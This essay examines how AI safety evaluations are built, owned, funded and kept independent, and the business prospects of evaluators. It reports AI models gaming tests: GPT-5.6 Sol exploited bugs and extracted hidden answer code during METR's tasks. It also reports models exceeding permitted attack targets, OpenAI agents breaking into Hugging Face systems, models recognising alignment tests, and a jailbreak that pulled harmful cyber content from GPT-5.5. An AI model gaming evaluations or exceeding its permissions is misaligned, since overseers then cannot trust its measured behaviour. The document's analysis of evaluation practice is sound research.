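# Independent AI safety evaluation as a business: ownership of methods, who pays, and public checking

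## How AI safety evaluations are made and who makes them

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Developers, the companies that train the models, run these tests before releasing a model and publish many of the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the release. A bad result can lead a developer to postpone the release or block some uses, such as help with hacking or building a bioweapon. Developers also use third-party evaluators, outside organisations that design, run or review tests, and demand for them is growing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that in September 2026 President Trump unveiled a document in which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia made a voluntary commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.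 There are still few such organisations. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes legislation on outside checks of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

### From a risk to a written conclusion

On 26 June, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol that illustrates the steps involved (METR, 2026). The evaluation concerned the risk of a catastrophic loss of human control over AI systems. Nobody can stage that event, so METR measured how capable the model is at long software and research tasks, which it regards as a precondition for such a loss.

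The evaluator then chooses the tasks. METR used a collection named Time Horizon 1.1. In its January notes on the collection, METR (2026) reports that it grew from 170 tasks to 228. Staff added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a model could score points without doing the task, or the scoring had errors. These changes affected the results. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The measured pace of progress since 2023 also increased, from a doubling every 165 days to one every 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and says this happens when an evaluator updates its pool without rigid selection criteria.

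A harness is the software, tools and instructions that connect a model to the tasks in a test. In January METR replaced its own software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the same tasks in both, and two, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in Vivaria. METR attributes only a small share of the overall shift in its estimates to this change. Other harnesses have affected scores far more, as in the case of ARC-AGI-3 below.

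A raw success rate means little without a reference point, and METR uses human working time. Its headline figure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against the common misreading that a ten-hour horizon means the model runs for ten hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. These long tasks matter most for the newest models.

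Then there is the scoring rule. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested in the same kind of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with these attempts:

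| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given; far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The spread is so wide because the estimate is the task length at which the success rate falls to one half, and it depends most on the longest tasks. METR had no data left on several of those tasks after discarding the cheating attempts. Neither of the simple rules is obviously right, because a model that breaks into the hidden answer has shown some skill, though not the skill the task was built to measure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6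 and behind its Claude Mythos under the standard rule. Under the lenient rule, it would be far ahead of both. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so the evaluator's choices can affect both the amount of cheating and how it is scored.

The last step is a written conclusion. METR declared none of the three numbers robust, but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own risk framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. The finding a policymaker would care about therefore rested on expert judgement, informed by some evidence from the developer, and hardly at all on the measurement. This is not necessarily a fault. A Canadian government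 guide, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to report uncertainty and sources of error, and METR did so at length, but a reader who saw only the "11.3 hours" figure would have badly misjudged what METR knew.

### One model, one test, two scores

The choice of harness can matter as much as the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, built it to measure general problem-solving, not danger, but it ran into a difficulty that applies to any capability test. About 500 members of the public played the games to provide a human baseline. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and it scores models by how efficiently they use their actions compared with that median.

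In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two top scores for the model, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. The two top scores came from different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap, because at the maximum setting Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

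OpenAI had been objecting to the official ARC-AGI-3 harness since July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two OpenAI staff members, criticizes the harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest moves once the record grew long. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replies that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a truly general AI ought to cope with it. Both positions seem defensible insofar as ARC Prize is measuring how models compare under equal conditions and OpenAI is measuring how well one model performs with the tools its maker sells alongside it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

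However, scores can lose their labels when people repeat them. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced the comparison that spread after the launch, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and pointed out that the older model's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like figure was 62.7%. The outlet admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same mistake.

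Outsiders can see how much the choice of method mattered only because METR and ARC Prize each published results under the alternatives. If either had published a single number, it would have been accurate under the rules used, but nobody else could have told how much it depended on them. Whoever controls an evaluation's method can choose each time whether to publish the alternative results.

### Capability, behaviour, safeguards and audits

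The METR and ARC Prize figures measure capability, or what a model can do, while behaviour tests measure what it tends to do unasked. In one behaviour test, which OpenAI described when it launched Astra, its staff gave models difficult or impossible tasks and watched whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. Such results are open to doubt because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe no one is watching.

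Safeguard tests try to get past the defences around a model, such as refusals and filters, rather than examine the model's inclinations. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says a developer's internal teams usually assess capabilities and then mitigations, with outsiders supporting either stage where the developer considers it appropriate.

An audit is broader than any of these. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit, as they define it, combines the two, assesses a developer against relevant standards, and depends on deep access to non-public information. It can cover matters that no test of a model would reveal, such as who could steal the model or how the company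 decides that a release is safe. Illinois's SB 315 treats audits and model testing differently. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), it requires large developers to retain a third party every year for an independent audit of compliance, but only requires them to publish a description of their approach to outside testing of their models.

Brundage and colleagues judged that auditing as they define it did not exist at the end of 2025, when most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as an ordinary user. They propose four levels of assurance and place the best current work, including METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, at the lowest level.

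### Who does the work

Developers' own teams produce most of the visible evaluations. They know the model best and have the most to lose from a bad result. Non-profits are prominent among outside evaluators. They include METR, Palisade Research, Transluce and SecureBio, which tests biological capabilities. For-profit testing companies also do evaluations. Consultancies such as the British firm Adelard and Accenture, which works as an evaluator embedded at Anthropic, have moved in from other kinds of assurance work.

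Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have examined models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that they found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues doubt, however, that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the testing, and they argue for private auditors under public oversight. Universities contribute benchmarks and much of the research on questions that developers neglect. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 third-party sources on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, and found that the developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial.

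Several organisations can share the work on one evaluation. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) list four ways to develop a test: by a government, by a government with contractors, by third parties on grants, or by the AI company itself. They note that the line between developing a test and conducting it can blur. The organisation that makes a test also may not own it. The research organisation Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the mathematics questions, owned them, and had access to all the problems and solutions except for a held-back set of 50.

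Helping to design an evaluation does not bring control over how it is run. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the three published joint exercises of an international network of government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating data to designing tasks on fraud and impersonation, but the record shows no case of it running a model itself.

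The term "third-party" is used inconsistently. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) reserves it for researchers who have no contract with the developer, and calls contracted work "second-party". METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, so its test would hardly qualify as third-party by that definition. The broader definition includes any organisation other than the developer, whoever pays it.

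*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping from 2026, listed every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and traced each one to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and roughly 165 were external. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and in some cases a developer funds an evaluator that helps to assess it. The funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

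These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, so they omit any undisclosed payments. Developers write the system cards, and Brundage and colleagues note that these sometimes leave outside evaluators unnamed, so the true outside share could well be higher. The 68% is based on the number of evaluations, not on how much they influenced release decisions. The figures are still the best available picture of the market, and they show that it is small, with few customers and few funders.

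It is far from clear that anyone can build a lasting business on AI safety evaluation. Tests become less useful as models improve, and METR said in January that its newly enlarged collection already held relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. An evaluation company would have to keep making new tests, and it would need something that competitors or the developers' own teams could not simply copy. Customers also have unusual power over evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that frontier companies now choose and pay for their own evaluations, which rewards lenient evaluators with repeat business. There are exceptions, such as METR, which says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products. Evaluators therefore also face the question of what would make their results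 believable to someone who trusts neither them nor the developers that hire them.

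## What makes an evaluation proprietary and what makes it independent

An evaluation is proprietary to the extent that one owner can stop other people from using or inspecting it, and independent to the extent that the developer of the tested model cannot control it. A proprietary evaluation can be independent, for example when an evaluator keeps its test secret from everyone, including the developer. Publication doesn't make an evaluation independent, since a developer can publish every detail of a test that only its own staff ran. People often confuse the two properties, perhaps because a confidentiality agreement with a developer tends to limit both public access and the evaluator's independence. An owner can also publish some parts of an evaluation and withhold others, and a developer can control some of the arrangements around a test and leave the rest to the evaluator.

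### The parts of an evaluation that someone can own

The most obvious things to own in an evaluation are its tasks and their answers, which need not belong to whoever wrote them, as with the FrontierMath questions that Epoch AI produced and OpenAI owns. There are also good reasons other than profit to withhold them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, because a model may have seen a public task in training or may find the answer online during the test. Canada's AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency by default but accepts what it calls selective disclosure. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators would withhold material such as biological or cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards.

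An evaluator can publish a scoring rule without showing how it applied the rule. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw success rate implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. After human reviewers discounted the successes that came from cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Anyone checking that correction would need the transcripts of the attempts as well as the rule.

Harnesses are often open. METR now uses the open-source Inspect, and OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as a shared harness for comparing coding models. But some harnesses are too dangerous to publish, such as one that staff at the UK AI Security Institute built to apply the same GPT-5.5 jailbreak throughout a conversation. The token budget should be considered alongside the harness because it also affects the score. In the institute's simulated cyberattacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million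 tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still increasing at 100 million. There seems to be little reason to withhold the budget, since a developer can't learn anything about the questions from it.

Ownership is more awkward for raw results, which contain material from both the evaluator and the developer. Apollo Research, an evaluator specialising in deceptive AI behaviour, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it understood that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning traces, which record its intermediate reasoning, showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples, against 0% in the comparison samples. The scores alone would have been more reassuring than the evidence warranted. Apollo could see this because OpenAI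 had shared the traces, which no outsider can demand.

Contracts can also give the developer control over the evaluator's own work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. They class the tester's work product as confidential, allow the tester to use it for research and education but not commercially, and require OpenAI's written approval before publication. The wording covers agreements in which the tester keeps the rights to its work and others in which OpenAI licenses them back. One excerpt relaxes the confidentiality rule for non-commercial publications about model versions that OpenAI has released. The excerpts are only illustrative, and a large evaluator may well negotiate better terms. Still, under terms like these, an evaluation company could not sell what it learned from testing unreleased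 models.

An organisation can acquire the right to run a test without owning the test itself. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that developers submit their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them on a wider range of models and distribute the results while keeping the tests secret. In their study of who controls evaluation infrastructure, Adan and colleagues cite the EU's AI Office as an example of a body that ran tests designed by others.

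### How a developer can control an outside evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) lists "methodological independence" among the benefits of outside assessment. An evaluator that is independent in the sense of bringing its own methods can still depend on the developer for almost everything else. Under Adan and colleagues' stricter definition, independent evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They also need the means to run and repeat their tests, and institutions stable enough to keep going.

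Money is the most discussed form of influence, but even then it is unclear what counts as payment. OpenAI counts subsidised use of its models as compensation, whereas METR accepts free use and says it takes no other payment. Adan and colleagues treat such credits as giving an evaluator only partial control of its infrastructure, because the provider can withdraw them, but they count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts. This distinction seems right, because independence depends less on whether the evaluator receives something of value than on whether the developer can take it away after a bad report.

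The developer usually chooses the evaluator as well. Experts raised this concern in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 report on negotiations between developers and the evaluators who would work inside them. A developer's choices about reviews can bias the public record even if no evaluator softens a finding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that developers may be more willing to commission a one-off review when they expect it to go well.

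A developer's influence on the scope of an evaluation is easier to overlook. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, yet OpenAI provided the malicious queries on which the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards. The institute devised its own attack, which got harmful cyber content out of the model across those queries, so OpenAI's part in the scope did not produce a flattering result. That part would have mattered much more if the model had passed, because readers would then have needed to know what the queries left out. OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding product, because a stripped-down harness understates what the models can do, as it argued over ARC-AGI-3. That is plausible, and the request pushes measured capability up, which is the safer direction for a danger test, but the developer is still shaping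 the method.

Access limits every other part of an evaluator's independence. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure achieved partial independence at most. The sample is small and the researchers worked from documents, so the finding may not apply to the largest AI companies. But a similar problem arose at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators were free to reason about the evidence, but they didn't have enough of it because they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

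AI developers and assessors are still negotiating who controls publication. In 2025 OpenAI said it reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. By October 2026 it was telling Reuters that it did not seek approval rights over the full text of reports.

The remaining source of influence is the staff's personal ties. An evaluator's staff may have worked for the developer, may hope to work there later, or may become friendly with the people whose work they examine. Developers also worry that an evaluator might carry trade secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but also make each evaluator more dependent on a single customer.

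### Where the published criteria differ

NPR found that outside evaluators work without uniform rules and in a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess. Several groups have proposed rules, and an older set exists for financial auditors.

AEF-1 is a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a consortium of outside evaluators, that sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the evaluator needs open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internals. The evaluator also needs enough time, enough computing power for exploratory testing, and control over the scope, the methods and how results are presented. The standard also covers transparency about methods.

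The Forum wrote about this again in a public letter in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to host embedded evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports the Forum's conditions for independence: evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the outcome.

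Brundage and colleagues cover audits of whole companies. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and they want standard terms of engagement so that a company cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence an audit supports:

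- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

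The levels mostly measure how deeply an auditor can see, though they are easily mistaken for a scale of independence. A firm that earns most of its income from one developer might get the access that AAL-2 needs, while an academic with no ties to any developer but only an ordinary user account might not reach AAL-1. The scheme therefore needs its separate safeguards on independence, because without them a high level would lend authority to an auditor with strong reasons to be lenient.

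OpenAI's guidance of May 2026 covers what readers need to know to interpret a result. It recommends that, as far as security and confidentiality allow, reports state whether the test measures a capability, compares systems or probes safeguards, and describe the tasks, the exact system tested, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's best performance, and the checks for problems such as contamination. Much of this advice would have prevented the confusion over GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. However, the guidance sets no rules on payment, selection or conflicts of interest, and a developer could follow it in full while testing its own model.

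In American auditing, the older model, companies pay their own auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has rules defining which financial, employment and business relationships impair an auditor's independence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audit firms, also requires disclosure.

| Criteria | Payment by the developer or audited company | Control of conclusions | Other ties |
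|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Not among the conditions that Adan and colleagues list | The evaluator controls scope, methods and presentation | Not among the conditions listed |
| Brundage and colleagues | Auditors disclose it; alternatives need urgent exploration | The auditor decides; the company can correct factual errors | Cooling-off periods in both directions |
| Evaluators' letter | No significant commercial ties and no payment that depends on the outcome | The evaluator has full editorial control | Evaluators disclose and manage them |
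| OpenAI, May 2026 | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| US auditor rules | The company pays; rules define which financial relationships impair independence | The auditor issues its own opinion | Yearly written disclosure; cooling-off periods |

The people who wrote these criteria have interests of their own. The Forum represents evaluators, Brundage's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and OpenAI is a customer. It is not too surprising that the evaluators' documents are strictest about access and editorial control, while OpenAI's is strictest about whether the harness fairly shows what its models can do.

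The sources come closest to agreeing that payment should not depend on the result. The letter rules out such payment, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it never makes it. They differ more on ordinary fees. OpenAI offers compensation to all its assessors, though some decline it, and describes this as a way to keep the field funded. Brundage and colleagues treat dependence on the audited company as a danger to reduce.

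The letter's position on fees is less clear, because it depends on what "significant" means. On a strict reading, a contract to evaluate a developer's models counts as a commercial tie, and any evaluator that earned much from such contracts would fail the test. But that reading would make the letter's separate objection to outcome-dependent payment almost redundant, which suggests that its signatories had other dealings in mind, such as a consultancy that also sells the developer's products. An evaluation business could operate under this looser reading, but probably not under the strict one.

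People disagree about what makes a fee harmful. If evaluators are lenient out of gratitude or familiarity, any payment from the developer is suspect. But if they are lenient because they might lose the next contract, a fee could be harmless as long as the developer cannot choose who receives it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, relies on something like the second view in proposing that frontier developers pool their money in a common fund for assessments. Standard terms of engagement aim to address the same problem by making it harder to reward leniency.

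Auditing also has an enforcer, which none of the AI criteria has. An AI evaluator that ignored AEF-1 or the letter would risk its reputation, and a developer that did so would risk some bad press. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke accreditation. Until such a body exists, each evaluator has to negotiate for these conditions on its own, with a customer that can usually go elsewhere.

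### All four combinations exist

Openness and independence are separate properties, because there are real examples of all four combinations of them. Only one of the examples below is a test of danger in the narrow sense.

Adan and colleagues use AfroBench, a public benchmark of how well language models handle African languages, as their example of evaluators who both design and run a test. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a programme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched in July 2026, is at the closed end of independent testing. It offers tests on data that developers never see, in an environment that keeps the data out of training sets. NIST provides common data, metrics and scoring, according to its road map (NIST, 2026). Developers take part voluntarily, and ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that NIST will publish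 the results and has already published specifications for the first three tasks.

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, is an open test that the developer controlled. OpenAI's staff tried to retrain the model to reach a dangerous level of skill in biology or hacking, to see whether a malicious user could, and published the method in a paper. OpenAI also keeps part of GDPval, its benchmark of economically useful work, private. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* gives this private portion as an example of a test that outside organisations could run instead.

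| Example | Open or withheld | Who pays, selects and sets the scope | Who has access and controls the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfroBench: open, largely independent | Public benchmark, published results | The evaluators choose the tasks and models, within limited resources | The evaluators run the tests and report the findings |
| AITE: proprietary data, largely independent | NIST withholds the test data; task specifications and results are public | A government body runs it and sets the tasks; developers decide whether to take part | NIST controls the data and the scoring and publishes the results |
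| gpt-oss misuse test: open method, not independent | OpenAI published the method and the model's weights | OpenAI designed the test and invited the outside reviewers | OpenAI ran the experiments and decided which recommendations to adopt |
| Private part of GDPval: proprietary, not independent | OpenAI withholds the tasks | OpenAI | OpenAI |

AITE and the private part of GDPval both withhold their questions, probably for much the same reason, to keep them out of training data. They differ in who holds the questions. Secrecy alone is therefore poor evidence either that an evaluator has something to hide or that a result is rigorous. However, a developer that expects a bad result from AITE can decline to submit its model, which leaves a score missing no matter how honestly NIST runs the evaluation.

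The gpt-oss case is the most likely to mislead, because OpenAI kept control of the test even though outside assessors helped improve it. They reviewed the method over several weeks, and their comments changed the final procedure. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others, which is more than most developers do. But the assessors did not run the experiments, and OpenAI explained that few organisations outside the major AI companies could have. A published method is a weaker check when hardly anyone can repeat it.

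Most third-party safety evaluations fall between these extremes. METR was fairly open about the harness and scoring in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol and took no fee, but the non-disclosure agreement and the reliance on OpenAI's benchmark scores still gave OpenAI some influence. Calling the evaluation simply "independent" or "not independent" would leave out most of what a reader needs to know.

### When disclosing a conflict is enough

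In American auditing, the SEC's rules prohibit some relationships because they impair an auditor's independence, even if the auditor discloses them. PCAOB Rule 3526 requires disclosure of other relationships. Before accepting an engagement and every year afterwards, the audit firm must describe in writing any that may reasonably bear on its independence, discuss their possible effects, and affirm that it is independent.

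*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* leans more towards disclosure. So few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them that banning everyone with a past connection to a developer would be impractical and would exclude some of those best able to find problems. This is a strong argument for allowing past connections but a much weaker one for allowing financial interests, because a shortage of experts does not require anyone to hold shares in the company they assess.

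The main weakness of disclosing conflicts of interest is that it tells readers a result might be biased but not by how much. If the test is open and the model is available, a sceptic can run the test again. Readers can do very little with the warning if the evaluator studied an unreleased model, used secret tasks and relied on confidential records. Being proprietary and being independent are separate properties, but the more of an evaluation is proprietary, the more its credibility depends on the evaluator having no serious conflict, and the stronger the case for banning such conflicts.

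A ban on payment that depends on the outcome seems clearly right, and nobody in this debate defends such payment. Owning shares in the developer belongs in the same category, because a finding that delayed a major release could lower their value, so the evaluator would in effect be paid for good news. This is a realistic concern because, as Reuters notes, AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings.

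Future jobs need a separate rule, because an evaluator who softens a report in the hope of being hired has nothing to disclose when the report comes out. By the time the job appears, the report has already had its effect. A cooling-off period addresses this but makes evaluators harder to recruit. Disclosure is better suited to past employment, which is already on record, and colleagues without the same history can review the work.

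An evaluation can fall somewhere between proprietary and independent when there are limits on what the evaluator can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a November 2026 commentary by thezvi, quotes Apollo Research's terms for its embedded work at OpenAI. Under these terms, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Before Apollo can publish anything based on conversations with employees, it needs either OpenAI's formal attestation or its own confirmation. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can still keep some evidence from the public, but not secretly, and readers who see several refusals on one subject can infer that it may be withholding unfavourable evidence.

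An ordinary fee from a developer is the hardest case. If most evaluators accept money from developers, readers learn almost nothing from a statement that a particular evaluator has done so. A ban would solve this but would also remove the most obvious source of income for an evaluation business, and whether it would be justified depends on how much such payments change findings. In the meantime, evaluators could disclose more than the fact of payment, which alone doesn't show how much influence a developer has. A developer that provides 5% of an evaluator's income under a three-year contract has much less influence over it than one that provides 60% and decides at each release whether to hire it again.

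## The view that evaluation can be a lasting business

An evaluator with many customers has less to fear from any one of them, and some investors expect evaluators to attract many customers. In August 2026 investors valued Vals AI, which tests models on professional work, at $400 million. In October they valued Arena, which ranks AI models by public vote, at $3.1 billion. Many of the people who argue most confidently that evaluation will be a lasting business own part of such a company, so their confidence is weak evidence. Their argument is still worth considering because it draws on older industries in which firms have sold judgements profitably for over a century.

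### The case for a trusted scorekeeper

A company that wants an AI model for legal research can't easily tell which one is best, and every developer has reason to overstate how good its own is. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote *Investing in Vals* for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led Vals's August funding round. They argue that when sellers know more than buyers, trusted outside measurement makes the market work better, citing Moody's and S&P in credit, auditors in public markets and UL in product safety. They think public tests can't do this for AI, because developers train on them and a model that tops a leaderboard may still struggle with messy real work. *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* (2026), by 8VC, which led Vals's seed round, makes the same comparison and adds that Vals has no model of its own to sell.

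The next step in the argument is that trust accumulates. In *Investing in LMArena*, written when Andreessen Horowitz first backed Arena (then called LMArena), Midha (2025) describes a loop in which more models attract more users, whose votes attract more models. A newcomer could copy the software but would start without the voters. Midha hopes that "Arena-tested" will become a seal of approval that buyers look for. Vals relies on experts rather than crowds, with lawyers, accountants and finance professionals helping to write its tasks. Developers use the results to find their models' weaknesses, and enterprises use them to decide what to deploy.

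A measure that everyone quotes is also hard to replace. Once one developer reports a score at a launch, its competitors look evasive if they omit theirs, and journalists and buyers learn to interpret the scores. Krishnan (2026), the head of Vals, writes in *Series A* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited its results in their model cards. A rival with a better test would have to persuade developers, journalists and buyers to switch, and those who switched could no longer compare new models with older ones.

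AI tests quickly stop being useful, as METR has found, which is an obvious objection to building a lasting business on them. Li and colleagues accept this and treat it as part of the business. They say that a benchmark every model passes has done its job, and that the company's value lies in its ability to build the next one. In May 2026 Vals replaced a finance benchmark called CorpFin with a harder test of spreadsheet modelling because CorpFin no longer distinguished between models.

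This is a good answer to the worry that an evaluator will run out of things to sell, but it weakens the claim about replacement costs. Customers who have to get used to a new test every few months might as well switch to a competitor's. The evaluator's name lasts, and perhaps so does a composite index whose component tests change over time, as the companies in a stock index do. Vals and Artificial Analysis, another benchmarking company, both publish such an index. The investors are therefore betting on a reputation for making good tests, which is a less secure asset than a single measure that stays in use for decades.

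### What today's companies sell, and to whom

Arena has the largest published revenue of the companies discussed here. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Anyone can use it for free to compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, counts over 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly visitors. In September 2025 the company began selling detailed analyses of this feedback to developers and enterprises. LMArena (2026) put annualised revenue from these sales at $30 million in December, and by June 2026 it had reached $100 million.

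CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise* reports that the company raised a $100 million seed round in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026. Its latest round, $200 million in October, valued it at $3.1 billion, according to *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元* on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. That valuation is about 31 times the company's annualised revenue in June, which makes sense only if investors expect the revenue to grow and to last.

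It is too early to know whether Arena's business will last. Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, calls it "a durable business", but The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) reports that he also told TechCrunch that customers pay for what they consume. The revenue does not recur like a software subscription. According to the research firm Sacra, customers pay by the number of votes and prompts in each testing campaign, so demand rises and falls with model releases. Arena also has to pay for access to many of the models it compares, and for the computing behind its more expensive features, such as video and agents. An annualised revenue figure scales a recent period up to a full year, so it can't show how much a developer will spend after its next release, or whether it will return.

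It is also unclear what Arena's customers are buying. Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply developers with human labour for refining their models. LMArena says that the developers it works with use its evaluations to improve their products. That could be an excellent business, but a developer can buy this kind of feedback without caring whether the public trusts the seller, so the revenue is only partial evidence that people will pay for a trusted evaluator. The Next Web notes that the only other start-up built on crowdsourced model comparisons, Yupp, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million. Its failure left Arena without a direct rival, but also suggests that crowdsourced comparisons alone are not enough to support a company.

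Arena ranks some of the companies that pay it. It names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers it works with, and all three have models on its public leaderboard. In October it added a preliminary alignment ranking, so it now ranks its customers on safety-related behaviour as well as popularity. The new ranking scores whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute facts to the wrong source, or claim to have finished work they haven't. Several OpenAI models were near the top, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth, but that order is not evidence of favouritism. Critics have separately argued that large developers can game the main rankings.

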